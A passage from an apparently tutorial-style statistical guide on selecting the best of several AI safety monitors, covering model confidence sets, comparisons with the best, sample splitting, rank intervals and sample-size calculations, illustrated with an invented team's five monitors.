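The hand-worked version is conservative, as the figures for D show. T-max would give D about 0.12, which is close to elimination at the 10% level. At the 25% level, which Hansen and colleagues also use, both T-R and T-max would remove D, but the exact version would keep it.

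Most of this caution comes from the exact test. With a normal test for each pair, the Bonferroni figure for D would be 0.21, not far above T-R's 0.15. Hansen and colleagues reported in 2003 that a Bonferroni version had very little power. But in their simulations with ten candidates, it kept all five inferior ones even when they trailed by 14 standard errors. With a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs, a gap of about three standard errors is enough to eliminate a candidate, so something probably went wrong in that comparison.

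To get a strict 90% guarantee at any sample size, the team can multiply the p-value by ten at every step, even after eliminating E. The procedure can then eliminate one of the best monitors only if that monitor loses one of the original ten comparisons with a p-value below 0.01, which has at most a 10% chance of happening across all ten. D's figure would rise to 0.64, and the same four monitors would remain.

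### How many candidates survive in simulations

Hansen and colleagues simulated ten candidates with 250 observations each. They spaced the candidates' expected losses evenly, and varied both the gap between the best and worst candidates and the correlation between the candidates' losses. They ran each setting 2,500 times. The table shows the average size of the 90% set.

| Gap between best and worst, in standard deviations of the loss | Survivors at correlation 0 | Survivors at correlation 0.95 |
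|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.32 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.63 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 1.26 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 2.53 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

For a monitor that misses 15% of harmful transcripts, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.36. A gap of 0.32 standard deviations is therefore about 11 percentage points between the best and worst monitors, or just over one point between neighbours in the ranking. With 250 transcripts, between six and seven of ten such monitors would remain if their misses were unrelated. A correlation of 0.95 between their misses would eliminate many more, but the correlation between A and D is only 0.34. At a correlation of 0.5, the simulation left 4.7 candidates on average.

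Coverage was close to the theoretical guarantee. When all ten candidates were equal, the set contained all of them in 88% to 90% of the runs. With 100 equal candidates, the figure was 87% to 88%. When one of the ten candidates was the single best, the set contained it in at least 98.8% of the runs.

In another design, one candidate was 0.2 standard deviations better than nine equal ones, or about 7 percentage points in detection rate. Hansen and colleagues report that removing all nine took about 800 observations. When two or five of the ten candidates were tied for best, about 500 observations were enough to remove the rest.

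They attribute these results to T-max, but the figure of 800 doesn't fit their formula for it. Each of the nine inferior candidates is only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the average of the ten. With uncorrelated losses and 800 observations, T-max would reject at the first step in only about a third of samples. The figure does fit T-R. It would also fit a version of T-max that ignores signs, because the best candidate's distance from the average would then count too. Barde (2025) writes T-max this way in *Large-scale model comparison with fast model confidence sets*.

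### Fifty-five volatility models

Volatility models are financial risk models that predict how strongly a price will fluctuate. In 2003, Hansen and colleagues compared 55 of them on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They fitted each model to 1,000 trading days and used it to forecast the volatility on each of the next 802. They measured the loss by comparing the forecasts with estimates of actual volatility based on prices during the day.

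At the 90% level, T-R left 23 models when the loss was squared error and one when it was absolute error. Squared error gives a lot of weight to a few days with very large errors, which makes the average loss noisier and the models harder to separate. But absolute error left only one model partly because of the confidence level. Another 23 models had an MCS p-value of 0.054, so they would have remained at the 95% level.

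The model NAGARCH22 survived under squared error although its average loss was 2.01, the fifth worst of the 55. Many models with losses around 1.7 were eliminated, and the best model had a loss of 1.53. NAGARCH22 survived because its loss relative to the other models varied much more than most, so the test could not rule out chance as the reason for its high average. An erratic monitor could survive the same way, for example one that catches many attacks the others miss and misses many they catch.

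Surviving is therefore not evidence that a monitor is good. With only ten transcripts, the hand-worked version would remove a monitor only if another caught everything it caught, plus at least eight transcripts it missed, so almost any list of monitors would survive intact. D is still in the invented team's set, even though the data are consistent with it being 17 points worse than A. If all five monitors were too weak to deploy, the set would still contain the least weak ones.

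### The set depends on the starting list

If the invented team had tested only A, D and E, the first step would have removed E as before. That would have left one pair, A and D, whose p-value of 0.064 would not have been multiplied by anything. The second step would then have removed D at the 10% level. D stays in the full comparison because B and C add comparisons in which a large difference could turn up by chance.

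Leaving failed variants off the list can therefore make the set look smaller and more certain than it is. Barde also points out that the procedure has no penalty for overfitting, so it does not adjust the loss of a monitor that was tuned on the test transcripts.

Barde reviewed the 200 most cited papers that use model confidence sets and found a median of 11 candidates. Most of these papers propose a new method and compare it with a few standard ones, so readers learn little about how the new method compares with the rest of the field. Barde's algorithm makes it easier to extend a comparison later. It starts with two candidates and adds the others one at a time, updating the order of elimination and the p-values. New calculations must use the same bootstrap resamples as the old ones. An added candidate can change the result for those already tested. For example, adding B and C to a comparison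 of A, D and E would return D to the confidence set.

The theory assumes that the loss difference between any two candidates varies from case to case, which fails when two candidates never disagree. If two versions of a monitor give the same verdict on all 100 transcripts, t_ij is zero divided by zero, and software may stop with an error or return a meaningless result. The team can enter the two versions as one candidate and report its result for both. Exact tests avoid this problem because a pair with no discordant cases has a p-value of 1.

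### Is the bootstrap good enough below 100 cases?

The standard version of the model confidence set relies on the bootstrap at every step, and bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no data are too narrow in small samples. This is less of a concern for the model confidence set, because the error rate of its equivalence tests depends only on how the bootstrap performs when the candidates are equal. An interval has to work for any true difference, including very lopsided ones, where the bootstrap does worst.

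Arawjo also tested the bootstrap in this role. At a nominal 5% level and sample sizes of 20 to 100, a bootstrap test comparing two equal candidates gave a false positive in 2.9% of runs on synthetic yes-or-no data and 4.7% on real data. In the worst settings, these rates rose to 11.0% and 12.7%. For several candidates, the closest evidence comes from the Romano-Wolf procedure, which performed well on average but was unstable with fewer than about 20 cases. This evidence is indirect because Arawjo didn't test the full elimination procedure.

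The bootstrap version is therefore defensible for the invented team. The exact tests with a Bonferroni correction are safer when the sample is very small or lopsided, the same conditions in which Arawjo prefers Shaffer's correction to Romano-Wolf. For graded losses, paired t-tests can replace McNemar's test.

Another alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the monitors' verdicts among themselves on each transcript, recomputes T-R after every shuffle, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original. Arawjo found that permutation tests of a single pair stayed near or below their nominal error rate on every kind of data he tried. With three or more candidates, however, shuffling assumes that the monitors are interchangeable in every respect. Two monitors built on the same model tend to miss the same transcripts, which violates this assumption even if all the detection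 rates are equal.

### An objection from finance

Critics in finance object that the procedure needs an unrealistically clear signal to single out the best candidate, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose an analyst has one year of daily returns for 100 unrelated trading strategies, of which 99 are equally good and one is better. The usual measure of a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns, expressed per year. When estimated from one year of data, it has a standard error of about 1. For the best strategy to have an even chance of being the only survivor of T-R at the 5% level, its true Sharpe ratio would have to be almost 6 higher than that of the others, and hardly any real strategy comes close to that.

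For monitors, the objection holds when the candidates perform about equally well. A's lead over B is 0.05 standard deviations of the loss difference per transcript. That signal is about as weak as the daily signal from a difference of 1.2 between the Sharpe ratios of two unrelated trading strategies. But A's lead over E is 0.38 standard deviations, seven times as strong, and a hundred transcripts are enough to detect it. Trading strategies rarely differ this much, but lists of candidate monitors quite often include a weak one.

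The critics also object that the surviving strategies often do no better on new data than the ones the procedure removed. If all the strategies are equally good, no method can pick survivors that do better later, but a valid procedure should then rarely remove any. Frequent removals suggest that the data violate its assumptions, for instance because returns include rare, very large jumps that one year doesn't represent well. Such jumps can't occur when the loss is 0 or 1, but they can occur with expected cost if a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. A few misses then decide the ranking, and the bootstrap can only resample the few in the data.

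## Other ways to form a set of possible best candidates

Other procedures give different guarantees about the best candidates than the model confidence set does. In a small sample, one procedure can keep a monitor on the list when another would drop it.

### Picking one candidate or keeping several

In 1954, the statistician Robert Bechhofer published a rule for choosing a single candidate. Before the test, the team chooses the smallest gap that matters, δ, and a probability of picking the best candidate, such as 90%. It then tests enough cases to guarantee at least that probability if the best candidate is truly at least δ ahead of all the others, and picks the candidate with the best average. Smaller leads fall in the indifference zone, where this guarantee doesn't apply.

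Outside that zone, the best candidate is hardest to identify when every other candidate is exactly δ behind. Suppose this is true of the five monitors, with δ at 5 percentage points, and any two of them disagree on 15% of transcripts. With a sample of 100 transcripts, the standard error of a difference would be 3.8 points. By a normal approximation, the best monitor would score highest in about 75% of such samples, so the team could promise a 75% chance of selecting it, but not 90%.

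Bechhofer's rule is also useful inside the indifference zone. Under the same assumptions, the best monitor has at least a 75% chance of outscoring every monitor that is truly 5 or more points worse, whatever the gaps are. When it does, none of those worse monitors can be the top scorer, so the team has at least a 75% chance of picking the best monitor or one less than 5 points below it.

Shanti Gupta's subset selection, from the same decade, guarantees with a chosen probability that the selected set includes the best candidate, however small its lead. The rule keeps every candidate whose average is within a distance d of the highest. For five candidates with independent errors and equal variances, a 95% guarantee requires d to be 2.16 times the standard error of the difference between two averages. If the five monitors had been tested on separate samples, that standard error would be about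 5.4 points and d would be 11.7. Monitor A had the highest catch rate, 88%, so every monitor above 76.3% would stay and only E would be eliminated.

In 1984, Jason Hsu added intervals to this approach, known as multiple comparisons with the best. Each candidate gets an interval for its true score minus the highest true score among its rivals. The interval is the observed difference plus or minus d, extended to zero if it lies entirely above or below zero. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true differences. D's interval runs from 20.7 points behind its best rival to 2.7 points ahead. E's runs from 29.7 points behind to zero, so E can't be the sole best.

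### Comparing each monitor with its rivals

These calculations ignore that the monitors were tested on the same transcripts. A paired comparison drops a monitor if any other monitor leads it by more than a critical number of paired standard errors. Each monitor is compared with four others, so at a one-sided 5% level, a Bonferroni correction leaves 1.25% for each comparison, which gives a critical value of 2.24. At the 10% level, the critical value is 1.96.

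| Monitor | Largest lead of a rival, in paired standard errors | Result at 5% | Result at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No rival leads | Stays | Stays |
| B | 0.54 | Stays | Stays |
| C | 1.08 | Stays | Stays |
| D | 2.11 | Stays | Goes |
| E | 3.77 | Goes | Goes |

Five monitors with four rivals each make twenty comparisons, but the team has to correct for only four. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (De Heide, 2026) explains why for the related problem of finding the best of several options by sampling them in stages. If there is a single best monitor, only one of the statements "A is best", "B is best" and so on is true. A false rejection can occur only in the test of that statement, so the team doesn't have to correct for testing all five. But if A is the best, B, C, D or E could each wrongly appear to beat it, so the correction has to cover those four possible errors.

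At the 10% level, this rule eliminates D, which the hand-worked model confidence set kept. D trails A by 2.11 standard errors, a one-sided p-value of 0.017. The comparison with the best multiplies this p-value by four, which gives 0.07. After eliminating E, the model confidence set tests six pairs for a difference in either direction. It therefore multiplies the p-value by twelve, which gives 0.21, or 0.38 with the exact McNemar test.

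The exact test would also keep D in the set in the comparison with the best, where D's adjusted p-value would be 0.13. The plan should therefore name both the procedure and the test.

### Covering each best candidate or all of them

The model confidence set multiplies by a larger number because it is designed to keep all the best candidates at once, a stronger guarantee that this section calls joint coverage. The comparison with the best has separate coverage, meaning each best candidate, considered alone, has at least a 90% chance of staying. If three monitors were tied for best, each could have a 10% chance of elimination, so the chance of losing at least one could be as high as 30%.

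In *Winners with Confidence*, Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024) also describe a weaker guarantee, that the set contains at least one of the best candidates. All three guarantees are the same when there is only one best candidate, but in a small sample near-ties behave much like exact ties.

Separate coverage is enough for a team that mainly wants to avoid discarding the best monitor. A team that wants to claim that every monitor it eliminated is worse than the best needs joint coverage, because that claim is true only if all the best candidates are still in the set.

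The simplest way to get joint coverage from separate tests is to divide the error level by the number of candidates. *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference* (Kim and Ramdas, 2025) uses this as one of its two methods. For the five monitors, an overall level of 10% leaves 2% for each monitor and 0.5% for each comparison with a rival. The critical value rises to 2.58, so D stays in the set and E is removed, as in the hand-worked model confidence set.

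Kim and Ramdas also argue that the proof behind the model confidence set has a gap. Hansen and colleagues state their conditions for fixed sets of candidates, but the set left after each elimination depends on the data. The gap looks repairable if the list of candidates is fixed and the sample is very large. Five monitors form only 31 possible sets, so if the chance of removing a best candidate while an inferior one remains goes to zero in each set as the sample grows, the sum of those chances does too. With 100 transcripts, those chances may not be small, but the strict hand-worked version doesn't rely on this part of the proof.

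### Choosing the rival on one half of the data

With a hundred candidates, each has 99 rivals, and a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons makes each test much less able to detect a real difference. Comparing each candidate only with its strongest rival would be simpler, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. Picking the rival with the lowest observed loss and then testing against it on the same cases gives misleading results, because that rival's lead is probably partly due to luck.

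Sample splitting avoids this problem. To test whether D could be the best monitor, a team would:

1. Use half of the transcripts to find the rival that seems to beat D most clearly.
2. Compare D with that rival alone on the other half, using a one-sided paired t-test.
3. Drop D if the result is significant at the chosen level.

It then repeats this for every monitor. Each monitor gets only one comparison, so the critical value at the 5% level stays at about 1.64, however long the list is. Choosing the wrong rival can't invalidate the test. If D is truly the best, no rival has a lower expected loss, so the chance of falsely rejecting D is at most the nominal level whichever rival is chosen. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*, apply the same idea to a much wider class of problems. They point out that splitting can make the set larger, and that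 swapping the two halves and combining the results recovers some of the lost precision.

Kim and Ramdas offer two ways to choose the rival. One picks the rival with the lowest average loss, and the other picks the rival whose lead over the candidate is largest relative to the noise in that lead. The second usually works better, because a rival that tends to succeed and fail on the same cases as the candidate is easier to distinguish from it.

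For the five monitors, splitting brings little benefit. The standard error on 50 transcripts is √2 times as large as on 100, so a monitor has an even chance of being eliminated at the 5% level when it trails the chosen rival by 1.64 × √2, or 2.33, full-sample standard errors. The Bonferroni rule requires a gap of 2.24 with four rivals, 2.33 with five and 2.58 with ten. By this rough calculation, splitting helps only when there are more than about six candidates. Splitting also makes the result depend on a random split, so the team should fix the split in its plan or average over several splits.

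The statistical guarantee for splitting assumes a large sample, but half of 100 transcripts contains only about seven on which A and B disagree. For yes-or-no losses, a one-sided exact McNemar test can replace the t-test in step 2. This test keeps the false rejection rate within its limit at any sample size, because the rival is chosen using other transcripts.

### Using all the cases without losing validity

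Statisticians call this problem argmin inference. The argmin is the position of the smallest value in a list, which here means the candidate with the lowest expected loss. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid giving up half of the data. For each test case, one could choose the strongest rival using all the other cases, compare the candidate with that rival on the case left out, and average the results. This uses every case in the comparison without letting any case influence the choice of the rival it tests.

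But the average doesn't follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. When two rivals are nearly tied, changing a single test case can change which one is chosen. Zhang and colleagues simulated this method with 50 equally good candidates and 100 cases and found a skewed distribution with irregular tails, which makes the usual critical values unreliable.

This method compares the candidate with a weighted average of all its rivals. A rival with average loss m gets a weight proportional to exp(−λm). Setting λ to 0 weights all rivals equally, which is stable but makes the comparison weak. If λ is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the apparent best rival, and the instability returns. The method starts with a small λ and doubles it while an estimate of the instability stays below a limit. The R package *Argmin Inference over a Discrete Candidate Set* (2025) calculates the resulting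 set from a table with one row per test case and one column per candidate.

### How the methods compare in simulations

Kim and Ramdas simulated 100 candidates with 1,000 observations each. The losses were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they measured how often each method eliminated a particular inferior candidate. They used three patterns:

- **Many equal rivals:** the candidate and 98 others are 0.1 worse than the single best.
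- **Gradual decline:** the candidate is 0.1 worse than the best, and the others range from the best to 0.9 worse.
- **Few close rivals:** the candidate is 0.05 worse than three tied for best, and the other 96 are hopeless.

The table shows the results at the 5% level, with a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring candidates' losses.

| Method | Many equal rivals | Gradual decline | Few close rivals |
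|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence set | 0.4% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Comparison with every rival, Bonferroni | 10.6% | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Rank intervals | 45.6% | 54.3% | 9.9% |
| Weighted rivals (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.7% | 43.7% | 48.0% |
| Sample splitting, one split | 44.8% | 50.6% | 25.0% |
| Sample splitting, ten splits | 58.9% | 72.8% | 37.0% |

The weighted rivals method performed best in the third pattern, but it eliminated a truly best candidate in 7.3% of runs there, above its 5% limit. The model confidence set made this error in 2.4% of those runs and in no runs of the other two patterns. Sample splitting kept the error rate near or below 5% in all three patterns.

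The comparison puts the model confidence set at some disadvantage because it guarantees joint coverage, while the other methods in the table guarantee only separate coverage. Kim and Ramdas also used a software package whose default statistic is T-max, which is weak in the first pattern. They reduced the bootstrap resamples from 5,000 to 100 because 5,000 took over ten minutes for one data set, compared with about a hundredth of a second for a single split.

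They also measured how often separate methods keep every best candidate. A 95% splitting method kept both best candidates in about 90% of runs when two were tied, but kept all of them in only about 60% when 20 were tied. Their two-step version for joint coverage first screens the candidates on half the data, then tests them on the full sample at 5% divided by the number that passed. It kept all the best candidates in about 96% of runs.

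Candidates far worse than the best barely reduce the power of sample splitting, because the first half of the data rarely selects them as rivals. Candidates that are noticeably worse than the best but could still beat it by luck cause more difficulty. If the first half selects one of these, the second half compares the candidate being tested with a rival that is hardly better. Kim and Ramdas prove that the smallest gap any method can reliably detect grows with the logarithm of the number of such candidates, and that their method achieves the best possible rate.

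They also applied the methods to two student competitions in which the entries were classification models. In the first, 44 models shared 183 test cases. At 95% confidence, splitting left about 17 models on average, the weighted method 33, rank intervals 39, Bonferroni 41 and the model confidence set 43. In the second, with 39 models and 1,236 cases, the figures were 20, 25, 29, 30 and 37, in the same order. Nobody knows which models were truly best, so these results can't show whether the sets included them. They suggest that the choice of method greatly affects how many models remain when there are many candidates.

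### Candidates that train on the same data

The team in the example received finished monitors, but a team that builds its own probes may have only one set of labelled transcripts for both training and testing. It can use cross-validation. The team divides the transcripts into, say, five parts, trains each design on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. This gives each design a loss on every transcript, measured on a version that wasn't trained on that transcript.

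Choosing the design with the lowest average loss ignores sampling error. *Cross-Validation With Confidence* (Lei, 2019) instead keeps a set of designs that contains the best one with a stated probability. For each design, the method subtracts every other design's loss from its own on each case, divides each average difference by its standard error and takes the largest result. It drops the design if that result is too large to be due to chance, using a critical value that accounts for the correlations between the differences. *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* (Kissel and Lei, 2023) provides the theory for this approach.

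Kissel and Lei compared this method with a simpler one that keeps every design whose interval overlaps the leader's. In 1,000 simulated data sets, the method based on differences kept considerably fewer designs and still included the best one at least 95% of the time.

The theory requires stable training, meaning that replacing one training case hardly changes the loss on a new one. Kissel and Lei show the effect of instability with a procedure that adds predictors to a model one at a time. Five predictors were equally useful, so stopping after three made the selection among them nearly arbitrary. The 95% interval for the model's error then contained the true value too rarely at every sample size they tried. After five or seven steps, coverage approached 95% as the sample grew. They also prove stability for some models trained by gradient descent, including a penalised logistic regression,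 a common design for a linear probe.

The theory also may not apply to nearly identical designs, because their loss differences vary so little that even small changes caused by retraining can be large in comparison. And the result is about designs trained on four fifths of the data, so a design that benefits more than the others from the last fifth could overtake them when the team trains the final version on all the data.

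Cross-validation also tends to favour models that are more complicated than necessary, because it can barely distinguish the right model from a slightly larger one that contains it. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) describes how choosing the simplest model in the confidence set can remedy this. In some standard regression problems, this method finds the right model as the sample grows, while ordinary cross-validation continues to make mistakes.

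### Confidence sets for ranks

A candidate's true rank is one plus the number of candidates that are truly better. *Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) notes that finding the best candidate is the same as finding the one with rank one, but that methods for ranks don't always work well for this.

Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm published a general method in 2024 and applied it to school results across countries and social mobility across neighbourhoods. The method compares candidates in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons with a critical value set by a bootstrap. If b candidates are significantly better than a given candidate and w are significantly worse, its rank among k candidates lies between 1 + b and k − w. The correction has to cover every pair when ranking all the candidates, but only the k − 1 comparisons with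 rivals when ranking one candidate chosen beforehand.

The invented team can calculate such intervals from its Holm-corrected comparisons, which showed only that A and B are each better than E. With 95% confidence for all five monitors at once, A and B rank between first and fourth, C and D between first and fifth, and E between third and fifth. A, B, C and D could each rank first, so the rank intervals also provide a set of possible best monitors with joint coverage.

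AI leaderboards have used a related rule. Chatbot Arena has ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. This rule gives only each model's best possible rank, and it relies on separate score intervals instead of direct comparisons. Applied to the Wilson intervals of the five monitors, it would put E second, because E's interval reaches 78.1% and so overlaps B's, which starts at 77.9%. The paired comparisons showed that E can be third at best.

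Some comparisons are meant to find the candidate that wins on the most datasets. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) treats each dataset as a vote for the algorithm that performs best on it, and looks for the smallest set of algorithms that contains the most frequent winner with high confidence. This criterion differs from average loss, because a monitor that comes second on every dataset would receive no votes even if it had the lowest average loss.

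### Which procedure to use

The numbers of candidates and test cases in this table are rough guides, because the candidates' correlations and the sizes of the gaps also matter.

| Goal | Procedure | Number of candidates | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one candidate within a stated margin of the best | Bechhofer's rule | Any, but usually few | Enough for the chosen margin and probability |
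| Avoid discarding the best candidate | Paired comparison with every rival | Up to about six | About 100, or fewer with exact tests |
| Avoid discarding the best candidate on a long list | Sample splitting | More than about six | Several hundred, or fewer with exact tests |
| Keep all candidates tied for best | Model confidence set | Few to a few dozen | About 100 with the bootstrap, or fewer with exact tests |
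| Keep all candidates tied for best on a long list | Two-step sample splitting | Dozens or more | Several hundred |
| Compare designs that train and test on the same data | Cross-validated confidence set | Few to many | Several hundred, with stable training |
| Publish a ranking | Rank intervals from corrected pairwise comparisons | Any, but the intervals widen on long lists | About 100, or fewer with exact tests |

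## Work out how many test cases are needed

If several candidates remain after these procedures, the team can collect more labelled cases. A short calculation gives the number needed, which is sometimes more than the team can collect.

### The formula

For two monitors, let s be the share of test cases on which they disagree, and let δ be the true difference between their detection rates. As in the paired standard error, the variance of the case-by-case difference is s − δ². If the detection rates were equal, the variance would be s.

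To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96√(s/n). For 80% power, four samples in five have to clear this threshold. One sample in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference, so the true difference has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

δ = 1.96√(s/n) + 0.84√((s − δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives the required number of cases:

n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − δ²))² / δ²

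Because δ² is usually much smaller than s, n ≈ 7.85 s/δ² is a good approximation. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) uses it as a slightly cautious planning rule and traces the calculation to Miettinen (1968).

The 1.96 comes from the error level and rises to 2.81 with a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs. The 0.84 comes from the power and rises to 1.28 for 90% power, which requires about a third more cases. The table applies the formula to the invented team's monitors and assumes that the observed gaps and discordant shares are the true ones.

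| Comparison | Discordant share | Gap in points | Cases for one test at 5% | Cases with correction for ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 26% | 18 | 60 | 100 |
| A and D | 19% | 9 | 180 | 310 |
| A and C | 14% | 4 | 680 | 1,160 |
| A and B | 14% | 2 | 2,750 | 4,660 |

A disagrees with B exactly as often as with C, but its lead over B is half as large as its lead over C. Because the formula squares δ, comparing A with B requires four times as many cases. The same relationship affects small studies of language models. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in their stored memory, reports an effect of 0.009 on 172 test items, when the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.033. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

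These figures rely on a normal approximation. The exact McNemar test is more conservative and requires roughly 2/δ extra cases, or about 20 for comparing A with D and 100 for comparing A with B. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so a team whose transcripts come in families needs more cases.

To name A as the best monitor, the team has to separate it from its closest rival, so the last row of the table gives the number of test cases needed. In the simulation where removing nine equal rivals took about 800 observations, the best candidate led by about 7 points, a much larger lead than A's.

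### Which numbers to put in

The observed gap is a poor choice for δ in a real plan. A's lead over B could be anywhere from −5.7 to 9.6 points, so the figure of 2,750 could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The team should set δ to the smallest difference that would matter to it, which it has already decided is 5 points. If two monitors disagree on 14% of transcripts, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 440 harmful transcripts for one comparison, or 740 with a correction for ten comparisons.

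The discordant share is harder to guess, but the team can estimate it from a pilot. Without a pilot, the team can calculate what the share would be if the monitors' mistakes were unrelated. For A and B, that is 0.88 × 0.14 + 0.12 × 0.86, or about 23%. Real monitors tend to miss the same transcripts, so this estimate is usually too high, which leads the team to plan for more test cases than it needs.

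A small gap can be stronger evidence than a larger one in a test of the same size, because the discordant share differs from pair to pair. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of helping models answer questions about videos. It treats a 3.0-point gain from adding evidence to the prompt as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, because adding evidence changed far fewer answers.

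Online calculators can give too many or too few cases. Many give too many because they are designed for two separate samples. On 40 pairs of language models, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose published formula is paired.) One tempting shortcut gives too few because it reduces the variance of one candidate's score to allow for the correlation but leaves out the variance of the other. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 cases, when the correct answer is 1,028.

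### The smallest difference a sample can detect

Often the number of cases is fixed, and the team wants to know how small a difference it can detect. Solving the shortcut for δ gives δ ≈ 2.80√(s/n). The table uses the full formula to show the smallest difference, in percentage points, that a test detects with 80% power.

| Test cases | 5% discordant | 14% discordant | 26% discordant | 14% discordant, corrected for ten pairs |
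|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | none | 25 | none |
| 100 | none | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| 300 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

"None" means that the formula gives an impossibly large difference. For 30 cases and 14% discordant, it gives 18 points, but two monitors that disagree on 14% of transcripts can't differ by more than 14 points. They would disagree on about four of the 30 cases, which is too few for a significant result.

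*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, includes a calculation of this kind for its 322 test items. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so at a stricter 1% error level the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points. The largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, and for systems that disagree on a quarter of them, *PolyRoute* gives a smallest detectable difference of 33.5 points. Two systems' scores can't differ by more than the share of items they disagree on, so no difference would be detectable, and *PolyRoute* sensibly doesn't rank systems by language.

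Zhuang and colleagues applied the calculation to compressed language models, which a team might also use to reduce the cost of running a monitor. They compared four models with their 4-bit versions on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. If a model and its compressed copy disagree on 10% of questions, the smallest difference that 500 questions can reveal is 4.0 points. With 5% disagreement, this limit falls to 2.8 points. The largest observed gap was 3.2 points, which is between the two limits. The researchers couldn't determine which limit applied because they hadn't kept the results for individual questions.

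### Why power calculated afterwards adds nothing

Putting the observed gap into the power formula after a disappointing result adds no information, because this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. Both depend on the observed gap divided by its standard error. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value to a lower power. For A against B the observed power is 8%, but this is not evidence that the test found nothing because it lacked power, since any non-significant result could be explained the same way.

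Kotawala cites Hoenig and Heisey's 2001 critique of this practice. He acknowledges that a related measure in his own paper, the actual number of questions divided by the number required for the observed gap, also adds no information beyond the p-value for a single pair. For example, a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions has a p-value of 0.049, and by this measure the benchmark has only half the questions it needs. The required numbers in the table for the five monitors have the same limitation because they also come from the observed gaps.

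It makes sense to calculate power for a difference fixed in advance. With 100 transcripts and 14% discordant, the team had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. That chance would be the same whether A had finished two points ahead or tied. The interval for the difference is even more useful.

### Why significant results from small tests are too large

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose A is truly 2 points better than B and they disagree on 14% of transcripts. With 100 transcripts, a gap must be at least 7.3 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour overstates the true gap more than threefold. By a normal approximation, the average significant lead for A would be 9 points, and about one significant result in thirteen would favour B. With 2,750 transcripts, the average significant lead would overstate the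 true gap by only about an eighth.

A team that publishes or acts on only the significant gaps will therefore overestimate how much it gains by switching monitors. A's 9-point lead over D may be an overestimate for this reason, because the gap between them had to be about 8.5 points to be significant. If the true gap were 5 points, only samples that overstated it by about 3.5 points or more would give a significant result.

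This selection also affects lists of findings. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for biases that language models fail to mention, using between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs in the final stage of testing. The effects it found ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points, and the smallest came from experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections. The other experiments may well have involved small biases too, but they would have missed most of them or exaggerated the few they detected.

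### The same method on 221, 662 and 11,435 items

The test sets in *Safety Game* vary enough in size to show how sample size affects statistical significance. The paper tests a new method for picking safer answers with the language model GPT-OSS-20B, and compares it with a baseline that ranks answers by the model's own judgement of whether they are correct. Of 221 items, only the new method was right on 50 and only the baseline on 35, a lead of 6.8 points (p = 0.13). Of 11,435 items, the counts were 2,250 and 1,938, a smaller lead of 2.7 points but with p < 0.0001.

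The two methods disagreed on just under 40% of the items in each set, far more often than the invented monitors. At that rate, the smallest detectable difference is about 12 points on 221 items and 1.6 points on 11,435. On the third test set, with 662 items, it would be about 7 points if the methods disagreed as often. No lead over the best baseline on that set exceeded 4.8 points, and *Safety Game* doesn't claim strong superiority on either of the smaller sets.

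Large samples also make non-significant results more informative. Comparing the method with another baseline gave a p-value of 0.85 on the 221 items and 0.81 on the 11,435 items, though the larger test used a different language model. On the small set, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +8 points, so either could be several points better. On the large set, it runs from about −1.3 to +1.0 points, so any difference is small.

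### Rare events

A large sample can still contain little information about rare events. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about 100 harmful ones, and the precision of a detection rate depends only on those 100. The 180 cases needed for A and D must all be harmful, so a team that labelled ordinary traffic at random would have to read about 180,000 transcripts to find them. This is why teams usually collect harmful and harmless cases separately.

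False alarms are also rare events for a good monitor. By the rule of three, a team can claim a false alarm rate below 0.1% if the monitor raises no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless transcripts. A monitor with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of passing this test. To give that monitor an 80% chance of passing, the team needs a little over 19,000 transcripts and can then accept up to 12 false alarms.

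When a rate is low, the relative precision of its estimate depends almost entirely on the number of events observed. With k false alarms, the standard error is about 1/√k of the rate. Two standard errors is therefore about 50% of the rate with 16 false alarms and 20% with 100. If the false alarm rate is 0.1%, it takes about 16,000 harmless transcripts to get 16 false alarms and 100,000 to get 100.

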